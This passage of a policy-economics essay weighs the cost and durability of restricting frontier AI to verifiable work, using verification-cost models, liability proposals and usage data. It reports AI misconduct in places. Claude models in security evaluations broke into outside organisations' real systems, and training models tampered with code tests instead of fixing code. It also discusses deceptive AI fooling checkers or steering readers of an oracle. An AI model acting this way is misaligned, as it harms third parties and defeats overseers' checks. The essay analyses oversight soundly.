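# What it would cost to confine frontier AI to verifiable work, and whether the restriction could hold

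## What confining AI to verifiable work would mean

Frontier AI systems, the most capable models at a given time, write software, prove theorems, draft contracts and advise on business plans. People can check some of this work before they use it. A program can confirm a proof line by line, and a developer can run code against a set of tests. Other work is harder to check. Two experienced lawyers may disagree about a litigation strategy even after the trial. Under one proposal, developers, firms and governments would use the first very powerful AI systems only for verifiable work, meaning tasks whose output someone can check reliably, at acceptable cost, before anyone relies on it. They would not use them for hard-to-check work, meaning tasks whose quality experts dispute, or can judge only late or at great expense, such as legal strategy, management, much of public policy and the choice of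 a research direction.

This rule (the restriction, for short) is meant to guard against faults that nobody would catch. A very capable system might give bad advice because its training rewarded answers that please people, or because it pursues aims of its own. If every output has to pass a check that the system cannot cheat, neither fault can do much harm through the output. But people would lose whatever the system could have done in fields where no such check exists.

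### Grades of checkability

A formal proof is among the easiest kinds of work to verify. The author writes it in a language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author. Such work is machine-checkable, meaning that a program can verify it without human judgement. Code that must pass given tests also counts, but the assurance is weaker. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI at ARIA, a British government research agency, explained that tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, while a proof that a trusted kernel accepts covers every case. People still have to confirm that the theorem, as formally stated, is the one they wanted, because the kernel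 confirms only that it follows from the axioms.

A human needs to check a translation, but a bilingual reader can compare a page of German with its English version and find most of the errors in minutes. The burden of checking, which includes the expert's time, the delay and any liability for a missed mistake, is small per page and grows with the number of pages.

An election forecast can be checked on election night, but a forecast about a new product line may take five years to check. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since three in ten events forecast at 70 percent should fail to happen, so a judge needs a long series of forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The people who wanted the forecast also usually have to act before the outcome is known. Most forecasting therefore falls outside verifiable work as defined above, even though the outcomes eventually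 become known.

Whether a constitutional argument is correct may never be settled. A court can rule on it, but the ruling settles who wins the case, and a later court may overturn it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The systematic flaws are more troubling than the lack of criteria, because adding experts to a panel helps when their mistakes are random but not when they all make the same mistake.

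Research varies widely in how easily it can be verified. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts it by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to change a number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and anyone can check whether it changed. Normal science, in which Carlsmith includes physics, biology and mathematics, raises fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running, but experiments and formal methods have given these fields a fairly strong record of agreement and progress. People can do little to evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, except think about it, and its record is much weaker. A ban on "open-ended research" could therefore exclude a few philosophical questions or a large part of science, depending on how the ban defines the term.

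### Checking the output or trusting the source

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a company's new kind of solar cell works. The buyer can put the cell in the sun and measure the current, or reason that the company has made many good cells before and would face ruinous lawsuits if it lied about this one. Carlsmith calls the first method output-focused verification and the second process-focused verification in his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* An independent auditor's report counts as output-focused because the auditor's honesty does not depend on the company's, but a report from an auditor on the company's payroll adds very little.

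Most everyday trust depends partly on what someone says and partly on assumptions about what they are able to fake. A detective believes an alibi partly because the story is coherent, and partly because few suspects could invent so much consistent detail. If the suspect had a superhuman ability to invent such detail, the same story would give the detective no reason to believe the alibi.

Output checks differ in how well they hold up against a clever, dishonest producer. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they are factors of a third, no matter who supplied them. Tests on a solar cell are less secure, because an extremely capable adversary might build a cell that passes the buyer's tests but fails on the roof. A code review that catches honest slips may miss a flaw the programmer hid on purpose. So nobody can write a permanent list of verifiable tasks. A task can drop off the list as AI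 systems get better at fooling the people who check, or join it as checking tools improve. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better tools will add tasks to the list, and the notes suggest that people with AI help could probably recognise a working cancer cure or solar cell by the ordinary standards of those fields.

People hire lawyers and doctors largely on process evidence, such as their training, their reputation and the threat of a malpractice suit. If developers could establish that a model was honestly giving its best legal advice, there would be little reason to keep it out of law. They can't yet do that, so the restriction depends on whether people can check the model's outputs. Researchers can study how a model's behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and they can try to read its internal workings, but a model that intends to mislead them can interfere with the first kind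 of evidence and perhaps the second. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers cannot guarantee intended behaviour and that many of the properties that human oversight depends on are getting weaker.

An AI can behave unsafely while producing an output that can be checked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that came to light in 2026, in which Claude models searching for a secret string in scored security tests broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Checking the answer could not help in this case, and the audits had not supplied the necessary evidence of how the models behaved.

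### Three versions of the rule

A rule against hard-to-check work can forbid quite different things. Take a company that is wondering whether to sue a rival over a patent.

The strictest version is a no-production rule, under which frontier AI may not produce any hard-to-check work. The company's lawyers could have it confirm that every case they cite exists and that the quotations are accurate, but they could not ask it for arguments or for its view of their chances in the case.

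An advice-only rule would let the lawyers ask for both. They would then choose among the arguments, write the brief and run the case themselves, using the AI's opinion as they might use a colleague's.

Under a no-decision rule, the AI could also write the brief, answer the other side's filings and plan the next six months. People would still decide whether to sue, settle or appeal, since those decisions commit the company.

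These versions differ enormously in what they give up, and those that give up more also protect more. A no-production rule gives up all of the AI's legal judgement and most of its drafting, but no unchecked judgement reaches anyone. A no-decision rule gives up little beyond the time of the people who sign, but its protection depends on whether they can tell good work from bad, and this work is hard to check because that is difficult. A chief lawyer who cannot assess a 200-page strategy memo, and who has seen the last thirty turn out fine, will probably approve the next one as a formality. An advice-only rule slows this loss of scrutiny, because lawyers who have to write the brief will at least have thought about it, but it may not prevent it. An estimate of what the restriction would give up means little unless it specifies one of these rules.

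### The proof-only AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the trade-off between safety and usefulness as a dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, but Bob doubts that this is much safer. Alice proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link and running the AI inside three layers of simulation. Bob replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and suggests a small version of an advice-only rule, in which people ask the AI which of two policies is the better way out of the danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the reply, since an AI with bad aims could use even that one choice to steer events towards a hostile successor.

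Alice's last design allows only proofs of theorems that people have picked in advance, using the standard axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the system is now useless. Alice proposes asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, is provable from those axioms. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that the system could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. But it would have advanced the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's own organisation, by perhaps a week or a month, because the hard part there is thinking up the theorems. When Alice suggests that the AI might propose theorems too, Bob answers that this would give it a rich channel for influencing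 how people design future AI.

*Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares the result to scissors wrapped in foam rubber, too blunt to hurt anyone or cut paper. It adds that operators can believe a 1 in the surviving bit, because an untrustworthy AI could not easily fake a proof, but they learn almost nothing from a 0, because the AI could hide a proof it had found.

Here, "useless" means failing Bob's test of whether the system could avert a catastrophe from other AI systems. By that test, decades of progress in mathematics count for almost nothing. A company or a finance ministry would judge usefulness differently. Confining AI to verifiable work is also far less restrictive than Alice's box, since it lets people read the output and allows tested code, translations and hardware that engineers can try on a bench. But the pattern of the bargaining still applies. Each thing Alice adds back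 to make the AI useful, such as a choice between policies or an idea for a theorem, is something Bob has no way to check.

### Related proposals and what they concede

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a middle position in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination. Because he would restrict systems by these properties rather than by the type of work they do, a general question-answering model could still discuss constitutional law. But he also says people must stay closely involved and must not delegate key decisions, which comes close to a no-decision rule.

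In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" under such a restriction. Aguirre argues that people have barely begun to exploit the systems they have, that many of the best scientific tools are narrow, and that medicine already has plenty of researchers who would do more with better instruments. Cures would arrive later, which Aguirre calls "a real cost" without estimating its size. This optimism depends on such tools being manageable, which Aguirre expects at least while they stay about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025. Frontier models have since moved well past that level.

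Another proposal from early 2025 is called bounded AI. Its proponents want systems strong enough in one domain to deliver much of what superintelligence promises, but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. They conjecture that such systems are possible, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of concept. They hope developers would lose little short-term profit by switching. They concede that the approach rules out domains where mistakes could be terrible and understanding is poor. Their example is AI safety research, apart from subtasks that people can oversee or verify.

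*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes expanding the range of work that can be verified rather than confining AI to work that already can be. Its design needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then supply a proof of safety, or a bound on the probability of harm, before any output takes effect. The paper argues that such systems could plausibly remain competitive with AI that carries no guarantees. Much of the expense would be the one-time cost of writing specifications and building verification tools, which developers could reuse for later systems. They would therefore have less reason to skip these measures than ones that cost the same again for every new model.

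The argument about reuse is sensible, but the guarantee can be no better than the world model it relies on. A medical diagnosis agent, one of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give, would need a mathematical model of the human body. They acknowledge that accurate world models, precise specifications and verification at scale are all difficult, so the competitiveness they claim is for now a research goal.

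ARIA's programme on this idea originally aimed to show that AI under mathematical guarantees could earn money in demanding settings, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 restatement of the programme, judges timely international agreement less likely than before and redirects the money to verification tools and to making society more resilient. Ammann adds that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read and judge. The programme's target applications include balancing power grids, designing clinical trials and managing supply chains, with benefits that Ammann estimates at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If the tools succeed, some of the work that the restriction would forbid today, including management work such as running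 supply chains, would become verifiable, and the restriction would cost less.

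## Why costly checking does not stop deployment

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a firm that cannot afford to check an AI's work will often use the AI anyway, because the firm keeps the saving while much of the damage from bad output falls on other people. Their working paper models an economy on the way to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which they treat as AI that can act with broad autonomy across most kinds of work. The model can show where the pressure to skip checking comes from and what makes it grow, but not how large it is, because they do not fit the model to data.

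### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks and gives each task, labelled i, two costs. The first is the cost of having an AI do it:

c_A(i) = H(i) / [K × (A + P)]

H(i) is the difficulty of task i, measured by how many subtle variables a good answer depends on. K is the stock of computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and P is proprietary knowledge such as a firm's own records. Doubling K halves the cost of every task. Business strategy has a higher H than invoice processing, so it becomes cheap to automate later, but nothing in the formula prevents that.

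The second is the cost for a person to verify the result:

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is the expert's wage and t(i) is the feedback delay, the time until it is clear whether the output was right, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. S is the expert's accumulated experience, which lowers the cost because an experienced checker can often foresee how something will turn out. Computing power does not appear in this formula, so c_A can fall sharply while c_H stays the same.

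Catalini and colleagues justify multiplying a wage by a delay on the grounds that whoever approves a piece of work is answerable for it until the outcome is known, and the price of the check has to cover that exposure. An investor may read a start-up's proposal in an afternoon but be answerable for approving it for the ten years the company takes to succeed or fail. This reasoning is sound for an auditor who signs a company's accounts, but less convincing for a forecaster who only has to wait for election night. The formula is more useful for ranking tasks than for pricing any one of them.

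Hiring more experienced experts may not make each check cheaper, since their pay can rise faster than their speed. In one version of the model, the wage is proportional to experience, S, raised to a power greater than one. If that power were 1.5 (an invented value), an expert with four times the experience would work four times as fast but earn eight times as much, so each check would cost twice as much.

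### Four zones

A firm gains by automating a task when c_A(i) is below w, the cost of the human labour that the AI would replace. Checking is affordable when c_H(i) is below the verification budget B, the most anyone will pay to check that task. These two tests divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cheaper than labour** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
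| **Labour cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people. Human measurability, m_H, is the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share that meets both conditions. The measurability gap, Δm, is m_A − m_H.

In an invented example, an economy has 100 tasks. AI is cheaper on 60 of them (m_A = 0.60), people can afford to check 50 (m_H = 0.50), and 35 are in both groups (s_v = 0.35). The measurability gap, m_A − m_H, is 0.10. But 25 tasks fall in the Runaway Risk Zone, because people still do 15 of the checkable tasks more cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and identify m_A − s_v, here 0.25, as the source of the danger. As computing power grows, m_A approaches 1 but m_H does not. If AI became cheaper on every task and the same 50 remained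 checkable, the Runaway Risk Zone would cover half the economy.

It could grow further, because experience fades unless people keep practising. In the model, the stock of experience, S, settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d, where T_m is time spent on routine, measurable work, T_sim is time spent on simulated practice and d is the rate at which experience decays. When AI takes over the routine work, fewer juniors become experts, S falls and every check costs more. The restriction would not prevent this, because it leaves to AI the citation checks and routine code on which many juniors learn. Fewer checks could therefore be affordable even if the rule stayed the same.

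### What the firm gives up

In the model's terms, the restriction confines AI to the Safe Industrial Zone. The private cost is the saving that firms forgo in the Runaway Risk Zone: w − c_A(i) for each task there, less whatever losses from bad output the firm would have borne itself. More computing power raises this cost in two ways, by bringing more tasks into the zone and by widening the saving on each. A firm that gives up little by complying this year may give up a great deal in three years, under the same rule. (This is the price of a no-production rule.)

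Using AI work unchecked can save a firm money even when it leaves society worse off. In a hypothetical example, a memo costs 100 dollars when a person writes it and 2 dollars when an AI does. The AI's memo carries an extra 2 percent chance of a serious error, which would cost the firm 1,000 dollars and society, including the firm, 6,000 dollars. Using the memo unchecked therefore costs the firm an expected 2 dollars plus 2 percent of 1,000, or 22 dollars, which is 78 less than paying a person. It costs society an expected 2 dollars plus 2 percent of 6,000, or 122 dollars, which is 22 more than paying a person.

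The other 5,000 dollars falls on whoever relies on the memo or has to correct it. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues among the people who have to check, correct or reject poor AI output that someone else saved money by not checking.

Changing only the error rate gives these results, against 100 dollars for the human memo:

| Extra chance of serious error | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone | Firm uses AI | Everyone together gains |
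|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 12 | 62 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 22 | 122 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 52 | 302 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 102 | 602 | No | No |

The firm goes back to a human writer only when the error rate passes 9.8 percent, but society's break-even rate is about 1.6 percent. Between those rates, the firm's choice does more harm than good, and the restriction would prevent it. Below 1.6 percent, the restriction causes a net loss, which is 38 dollars per memo at an error rate of 1 percent.

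Liability moves the firm's threshold. With the error rate back at 2 percent, the firm switches back to a human writer once each error costs it more than 4,900 dollars, about four-fifths of the total harm. It might start checking at a much lower liability. Suppose a 30-dollar review catches three errors in four. If each error costs the firm 1,000 dollars, it won't buy the review, which would save it only 15 dollars in expected losses. Yet a reviewed memo would cost society 62 dollars, far less than an unreviewed memo or a human-written one. The firm saves money by buying the review only once an error costs it more than 2,000 dollars.

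Catalini and colleagues make the same argument in general form. Each firm bears only a fraction of the harm from its unchecked output (one-sixth in the memo example), so it spends on checking only until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own losses. A planner who counted all the harm would spend more. A firm's spending on checking falls towards zero as its share of the harm does.

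However, firms do not always check too little. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners choose how much AI to run and how much to check. If every firm checks more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces each owner's expected return. A small coordinated cut in checking would then raise welfare, unless the firms' AI also creates a risk common to all of them. Shifting some spending from AI capacity to checking would still help. The case for making firms check more is therefore strongest where the harm falls on outsiders, as with the memo.

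### If most unchecked work is good

The memo example departs from the Catalini model in one important respect. It assumes that 98 unchecked memos in 100 are free of serious error, and therefore useful. In the model, total measurable work is

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

where L_a is the amount of AI labour in use and s_v is now the verified share of that labour. The unverified share adds nothing. Some of it also does damage, which the authors call a "Trojan Horse" externality:

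X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

The symbol τ measures alignment, or how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unverified AI work counts for zero even when τ equals 1 and every system does exactly what people want. A rule that removes this work therefore causes society no loss by construction, and it brings a gain whenever τ is below 1. Counting unverified work as zero can't be right in general, because an accurate translation is useful whether or not anybody compared it with the original.

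Catalini and colleagues defend the assumption by describing unverified output as counterfeit. It passes the automated tests and earns revenue until the feedback delay ends, like a hedge fund that reports steady returns while it builds up hidden crash risk. This is a good explanation of how bad output survives and why firms would deploy it, but it doesn't establish that most unverified output is bad.

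If a share g of unverified output is good, and that output is worth as much as verified output, the useful part of AI labour is s_v + g × (1 − s_v), where s_v is the verified share. If 40 percent of the work is verified and 90 percent of the rest is good, the restriction removes 54 useful units from every 100 units of AI work and leaves 40. Bad output also does harm. If each bad piece destroys h times the value that a good piece creates, unverified use benefits society only when g exceeds h / (1 + h). That threshold is 50 percent if h is 1, so that a bad piece destroys as much value as a good one creates, 83 percent if h is 5, and 98 percent if h is 50.

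Whether the restriction causes society a large loss or prevents one therefore depends on how often unchecked work fails and how badly. Nobody has these numbers for hard-to-check fields. Telling a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent one takes roughly a thousand memos with known outcomes. *The Verification Tax* (2026) gives a similar formal result for audits of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If auditors want precision in proportion to the error rate, the number of samples they need grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that rate, so auditing a model that makes half as many errors takes about four times as many samples.

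### Cheaper checking

Anything that shortens the feedback delay or lets an expert check more work in an hour moves tasks out of the Runaway Risk Zone and makes the restriction less expensive. Catalini and colleagues recommend logs of what each agent did, displays that alert experts to odd behaviour, and simulated practice for juniors. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that everyone who relies on a scientific paper has to check it again, so a small saving on each check could add up across readers.

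AI might also do the checking. *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that language models may be relatively better as referees than as authors, in which case checking would get cheaper along with production. The Catalini model allows for this by replacing the cost of a check with the cheaper of two options:

c_H*(i) = the smaller of w × t(i) / S and ξ / K

Here ξ is the amount of computation an AI check takes. As K grows, the second option becomes almost free, and in theory nearly everything becomes verifiable.

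The paper calls this false confidence. Two systems with similar designs and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so the checker passes what the producer got wrong. The paper models this as a penalty that multiplies the rate at which alignment decays when AI does the verifying. In the memo example, an AI checker that missed one serious error in ten would cut the rate of uncaught serious errors from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If it shared the producer's blind spots and missed eight in ten, the rate would be 1.6 percent, and the memo would cost society 98 dollars, hardly better than paying a person. The number of approvals the firm saw from these two checkers would differ by only a couple in every hundred.

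Some evidence supports this worry. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output people in a regulated firm would have to review to keep errors within a set limit. With a plain tool, they had to review all of it. Making the tool cite its sources and state its confidence cut that to 49 percent. Having the AI also verify its own work cut it to 44 percent but took 2.3 times as long. Errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations, and only self-verification broke it. Similar problems occur in formal mathematics. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and relied mainly on other AIs to confirm that the translations meant the same as the originals. Lean accepted the resulting statements, but many of them were wrong.

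But the size of the penalty is an assumption, and Catalini and colleagues cite a case in which AI checking worked. AI models in training learned to tamper with the tests on their code instead of fixing the code, and a second model caught them by reading their written reasoning. The paper also recommends using models of different lineages as checkers, because they are less likely to share errors. AI checking therefore seems likely to enlarge the verifiable set by some amount. How much depends on how independent the checker is, and people have to test that independence against outcomes they have established themselves.

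### Liability instead of a ban

Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article published by MIT's Sloan School of Management, reports Catalini's view that calls to confine AI to augmenting human work are unlikely to hold, given the competitive pressure to deploy it. That restriction is closer to an advice-only rule than to a no-production rule, but a no-production rule is stricter, so it would forgo a larger saving and face more of the same pressure. The paper itself describes slowing automation as "a futile goal".

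The paper proposes making firms pay for the harm instead. In its model, a firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against ℓ × X_A, where X_A is the amount of damage and ℓ is the price the firm pays for each unit of it. If ℓ is close to zero, the budget falls to the minimum. The firm's best budget rises with ℓ and with how much AI it uses, and falls as its systems become better aligned. To raise ℓ, the paper proposes mandatory liability insurance or capital requirements that rise with risk. Commercial agents above a set level of autonomy would need financial guarantees in proportion to their scale and the harm they could do. Governments would first have to require incident reports and auditable records, because insurers need this information to price the risk. A market for such insurance has begun to form. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched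 an insured voice agent after a certifier had tested it with simulated attacks.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) repeats the call for liability, as do Wu's (2026) slides for a California state senator's public meeting, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*. Catalini's emphasis has varied. In an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini includes liability frameworks among the institutions to build, but the four priorities Catalini then names for governments are retraining, open-source models, public data that makes risk measurable, and better conditions for start-ups. Catalini also argues there that any AI rule specific enough to be useful will be obsolete before it takes effect. Liability law is more general than most safety rules, but legislators or courts still have to adopt it. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) notes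 that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive.

Where liability works, it has a clear advantage over the restriction. A firm that had to pay the full 6,000 dollars for each bad memo would keep using the AI at an error rate of 1 percent, and society would keep the 38-dollar saving. At 2 percent, the firm would buy the 30-dollar review, or go back to a human writer if no useful review existed. No regulator would have to know the error rate or decide which tasks count as verifiable.

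But victims have to show that the memo was wrong and that the error caused their loss. Suppose they prove this in one case out of four and recover their full 5,000 dollars. The firm's expected cost per error is then its own 1,000 dollars plus 1,250 in damages, or 2,250 dollars. That is enough to make it buy a useful review if one exists. If none exists, it is well short of the 4,900 dollars that would make the firm stop using the AI. Liability therefore changes firms' behavior most when a check exists that they would not otherwise pay for, and least when the work is hard to check.

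Insurance may also lead the people it covers to take less care. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this unless liability depends on whether the firm verified that the system stayed within its limits. Very large losses are harder to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks separately. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, it favours strict but limited liability, under which developers would pay up to a cap without anyone having to prove negligence. Catalini and colleagues concede that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of near-AGI systems.

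In the safest case in the table, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, the AI memo has an expected cost to society of 32 dollars. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that the memo contributes to a billion-dollar disaster raises that to 1,032 dollars. But a firm worth 50 million dollars can lose no more than its full value, so the same chance adds only 50 dollars to its own expected cost. Even with full liability for ordinary errors, the AI memo costs the firm 82 dollars, so it would still choose the AI over the 100-dollar human writer.

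## How much present AI use the restriction would remove

Developers' records of what people ask AI for allow a rough estimate of how much current AI use the restriction would remove, although nobody designed them for this.

### What people get from Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of studies of how people use its Claude models. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a classifier to label the main output of conversations from its chat product and from Cowork, an agent for office work. The classifier chose from more than 30 categories, such as document, script or recipe, and found an output in 93 percent of conversations. Explanations made up 17 percent of conversations, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. Conversational outputs, including explanations and guidance, made up about a third in total. Written deliverables, from reports to presentations, also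 made up about a third, and code and technical work about a sixth.

An earlier edition reported a much larger share for code. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from a week in February 2026 and matched each to an occupational task. On Claude.ai, the chat site, 35 percent matched computing and mathematical occupations. Part of the gap is probably due to the difference in method. When a programmer asks why a database is slow and gets an explanation, the conversation counts as computing work if sorted by occupation but not if sorted by output. Programmers were also leaving the chat site for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and for the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks rose by 14 percent in the API and fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai.

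The API also carries plenty of work that no program can check. Customer service is common there, and sales outreach and automated trading, which includes proposals for specific investments, each at least doubled their share in the three months to February. People also write blog posts in Claude Code, so a regulator that exempted the product would let through more than code. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt, while the median chat that produces one takes 13 rounds.

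Management accounts for 4 percent of sessions in these records, although managers make up 23 percent of the people who answered Anthropic's linked survey. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other things, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. The low figure may therefore reflect what people thought of the models' abilities in spring 2026, and be a poor guide to what they would pay for management advice they trusted.

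### Three rules applied to the same conversations

A machine-checkable rule would allow only output that a machine can check, such as formal proofs and tested code. A quick-check rule would also allow anything that a suitable person can check in minutes, such as a translation or a summary of a document the user already has. The quick-check rule is closest to the restriction defined at the start. A professional-judgement rule would forbid only the kind of opinion for which people pay a lawyer, a doctor, a financial adviser or a senior manager. All three are no-production rules here, so the AI could not produce the forbidden output even as a draft.

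Anthropic's categories describe the form of an output, which is a poor guide to how easily anyone can check it. A report, for example, might summarise ten pages or make a much harder-to-check recommendation about which country to expand into. The percentages in the table are therefore assumptions. Each cell gives a low, middle and high value for how much of that output the rule would remove, or one number where all three are the same. The bottom row weights these values by each category's share of conversations.

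| Main output | Share of conversations (%) | Machine-checkable rule removes (%) | Quick-check rule removes (%) | Professional-judgement rule removes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 17 | 100 | 25 / 50 / 75 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| Guidance and other conversation | 16 | 100 | 50 / 75 / 100 | 20 / 40 / 60 |
| Documents and reports | 15 | 100 | 40 / 60 / 80 | 20 / 40 / 60 |
| Other writing | 18 | 100 | 20 / 40 / 60 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
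| Code and technical work | 17 | 0 / 25 / 50 | 0 / 10 / 20 | 0 |
| Everything else, or no clear output | 17 | 50 / 75 / 100 | 25 / 50 / 75 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| **All conversations** | **100** | **75 / 83 / 92** | **26 / 47 / 68** | **6 / 18 / 29** |

For example, the middle value for the quick-check rule is 17 × 0.50 + 16 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.60 + 18 × 0.40 + 17 × 0.10 + 17 × 0.50, or 46.9 percent.

Explanations are hard to classify as verifiable or unverifiable. A reader can look up a date or follow a derivation, but people who ask for an explanation often know too little to notice a plausible mistake. Guidance is even harder to verify because people can't look up the answer to a question such as whether to leave a job. A rule that allowed only machine-checkable work would exclude even some code, since programmers write a lot of it without tests.

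The quick-check rule has the widest range because two-thirds of the conversations end in talk or prose, where people disagree most about what counts as checkable. Under the professional-judgement rule, guidance and documents account for most of the loss. More than 80 percent of the guidance is for personal matters, so the result depends heavily on whether a regulator treats private questions, such as one about a rash, as professional work.

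### The same rules at OpenAI

Programming has made up a much smaller share of use on consumer ChatGPT than on Claude.ai. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported that programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of its consumer plans, and that more than 70 percent of use was unrelated to work. The study left out business subscriptions, and usage may have changed since. If only programming had qualified as machine-checkable, the restriction would have removed about 96 percent of those ChatGPT messages, compared with 65 percent of Claude.ai conversations by the February 2026 count and 83 percent by the June count. The share kept would therefore have been four to eight times as large on Claude.ai as on ChatGPT.

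*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), an OpenAI working paper, covers business customers' use of ChatGPT Enterprise by task, industry and job. Its task analysis, which TechInformed summarised, sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, each six months after adopting the product, into 60 categories. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many users also did legal and regulatory work, market research, and financial and tax tasks, but these produced fewer messages.

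A professional-judgement rule could therefore remove a small share of messages but affect a large share of customers. A US Census Bureau survey of firms also suggests this. Of firms that use AI in at least one business function, 45 percent use it for strategy and business development, slightly more than the 41 percent that use it for IT.

In June 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64 percent of the output tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. If all of that were testable code and nothing else qualified, a rule limiting AI to machine-checkable work would remove 36 percent of the combined output. But programmers are no longer the only people who use Codex. By then, its weekly users had grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales since February,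 compared with fivefold in engineering. Growth that large usually starts from a very small base, so engineers may still account for most of the use.

Microsoft's office assistant might fare worst under a rule limiting AI to machine-checkable work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5.5 million M365 Copilot Chat sessions and found that writing was the main use, with decision making and strategizing among the others.

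### From conversations to revenue

*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) of about 100 billion dollars in July 2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives the same figure. Applying the middle quick-check estimate directly to that revenue would put the loss at 47 billion dollars a year, which is almost certainly too high because people who use AI for code pay much more than people who use it for memos.

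Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how large the difference is. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that business users on the Enterprise plan who do not code spend less than 75 dollars a month on average. The top 5 percent of Enterprise users who have Claude Code spend about 20 times as much, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In the Economic Index, a work conversation that builds an app also uses at least 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation, since the app takes more than three times the median for work conversations and the explanation about a fifth of it.

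The filing's revenue note separates sales by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for. Usage-based sales brought in 26.3 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of revenue, and subscriptions brought in 6.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Usage-based sales include customer service and trading as well as code, so 79 percent is not code's share. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed 2.5 billion dollars in February, an analyst said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That was about 13 percent of Anthropic's annualised first-quarter revenue. Code's share is at least that large, since programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools.

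Code's share of revenue therefore has to enter the estimate as an assumption, k. If r_code is the fraction of code that a rule removes and r_other is the fraction of everything else, then

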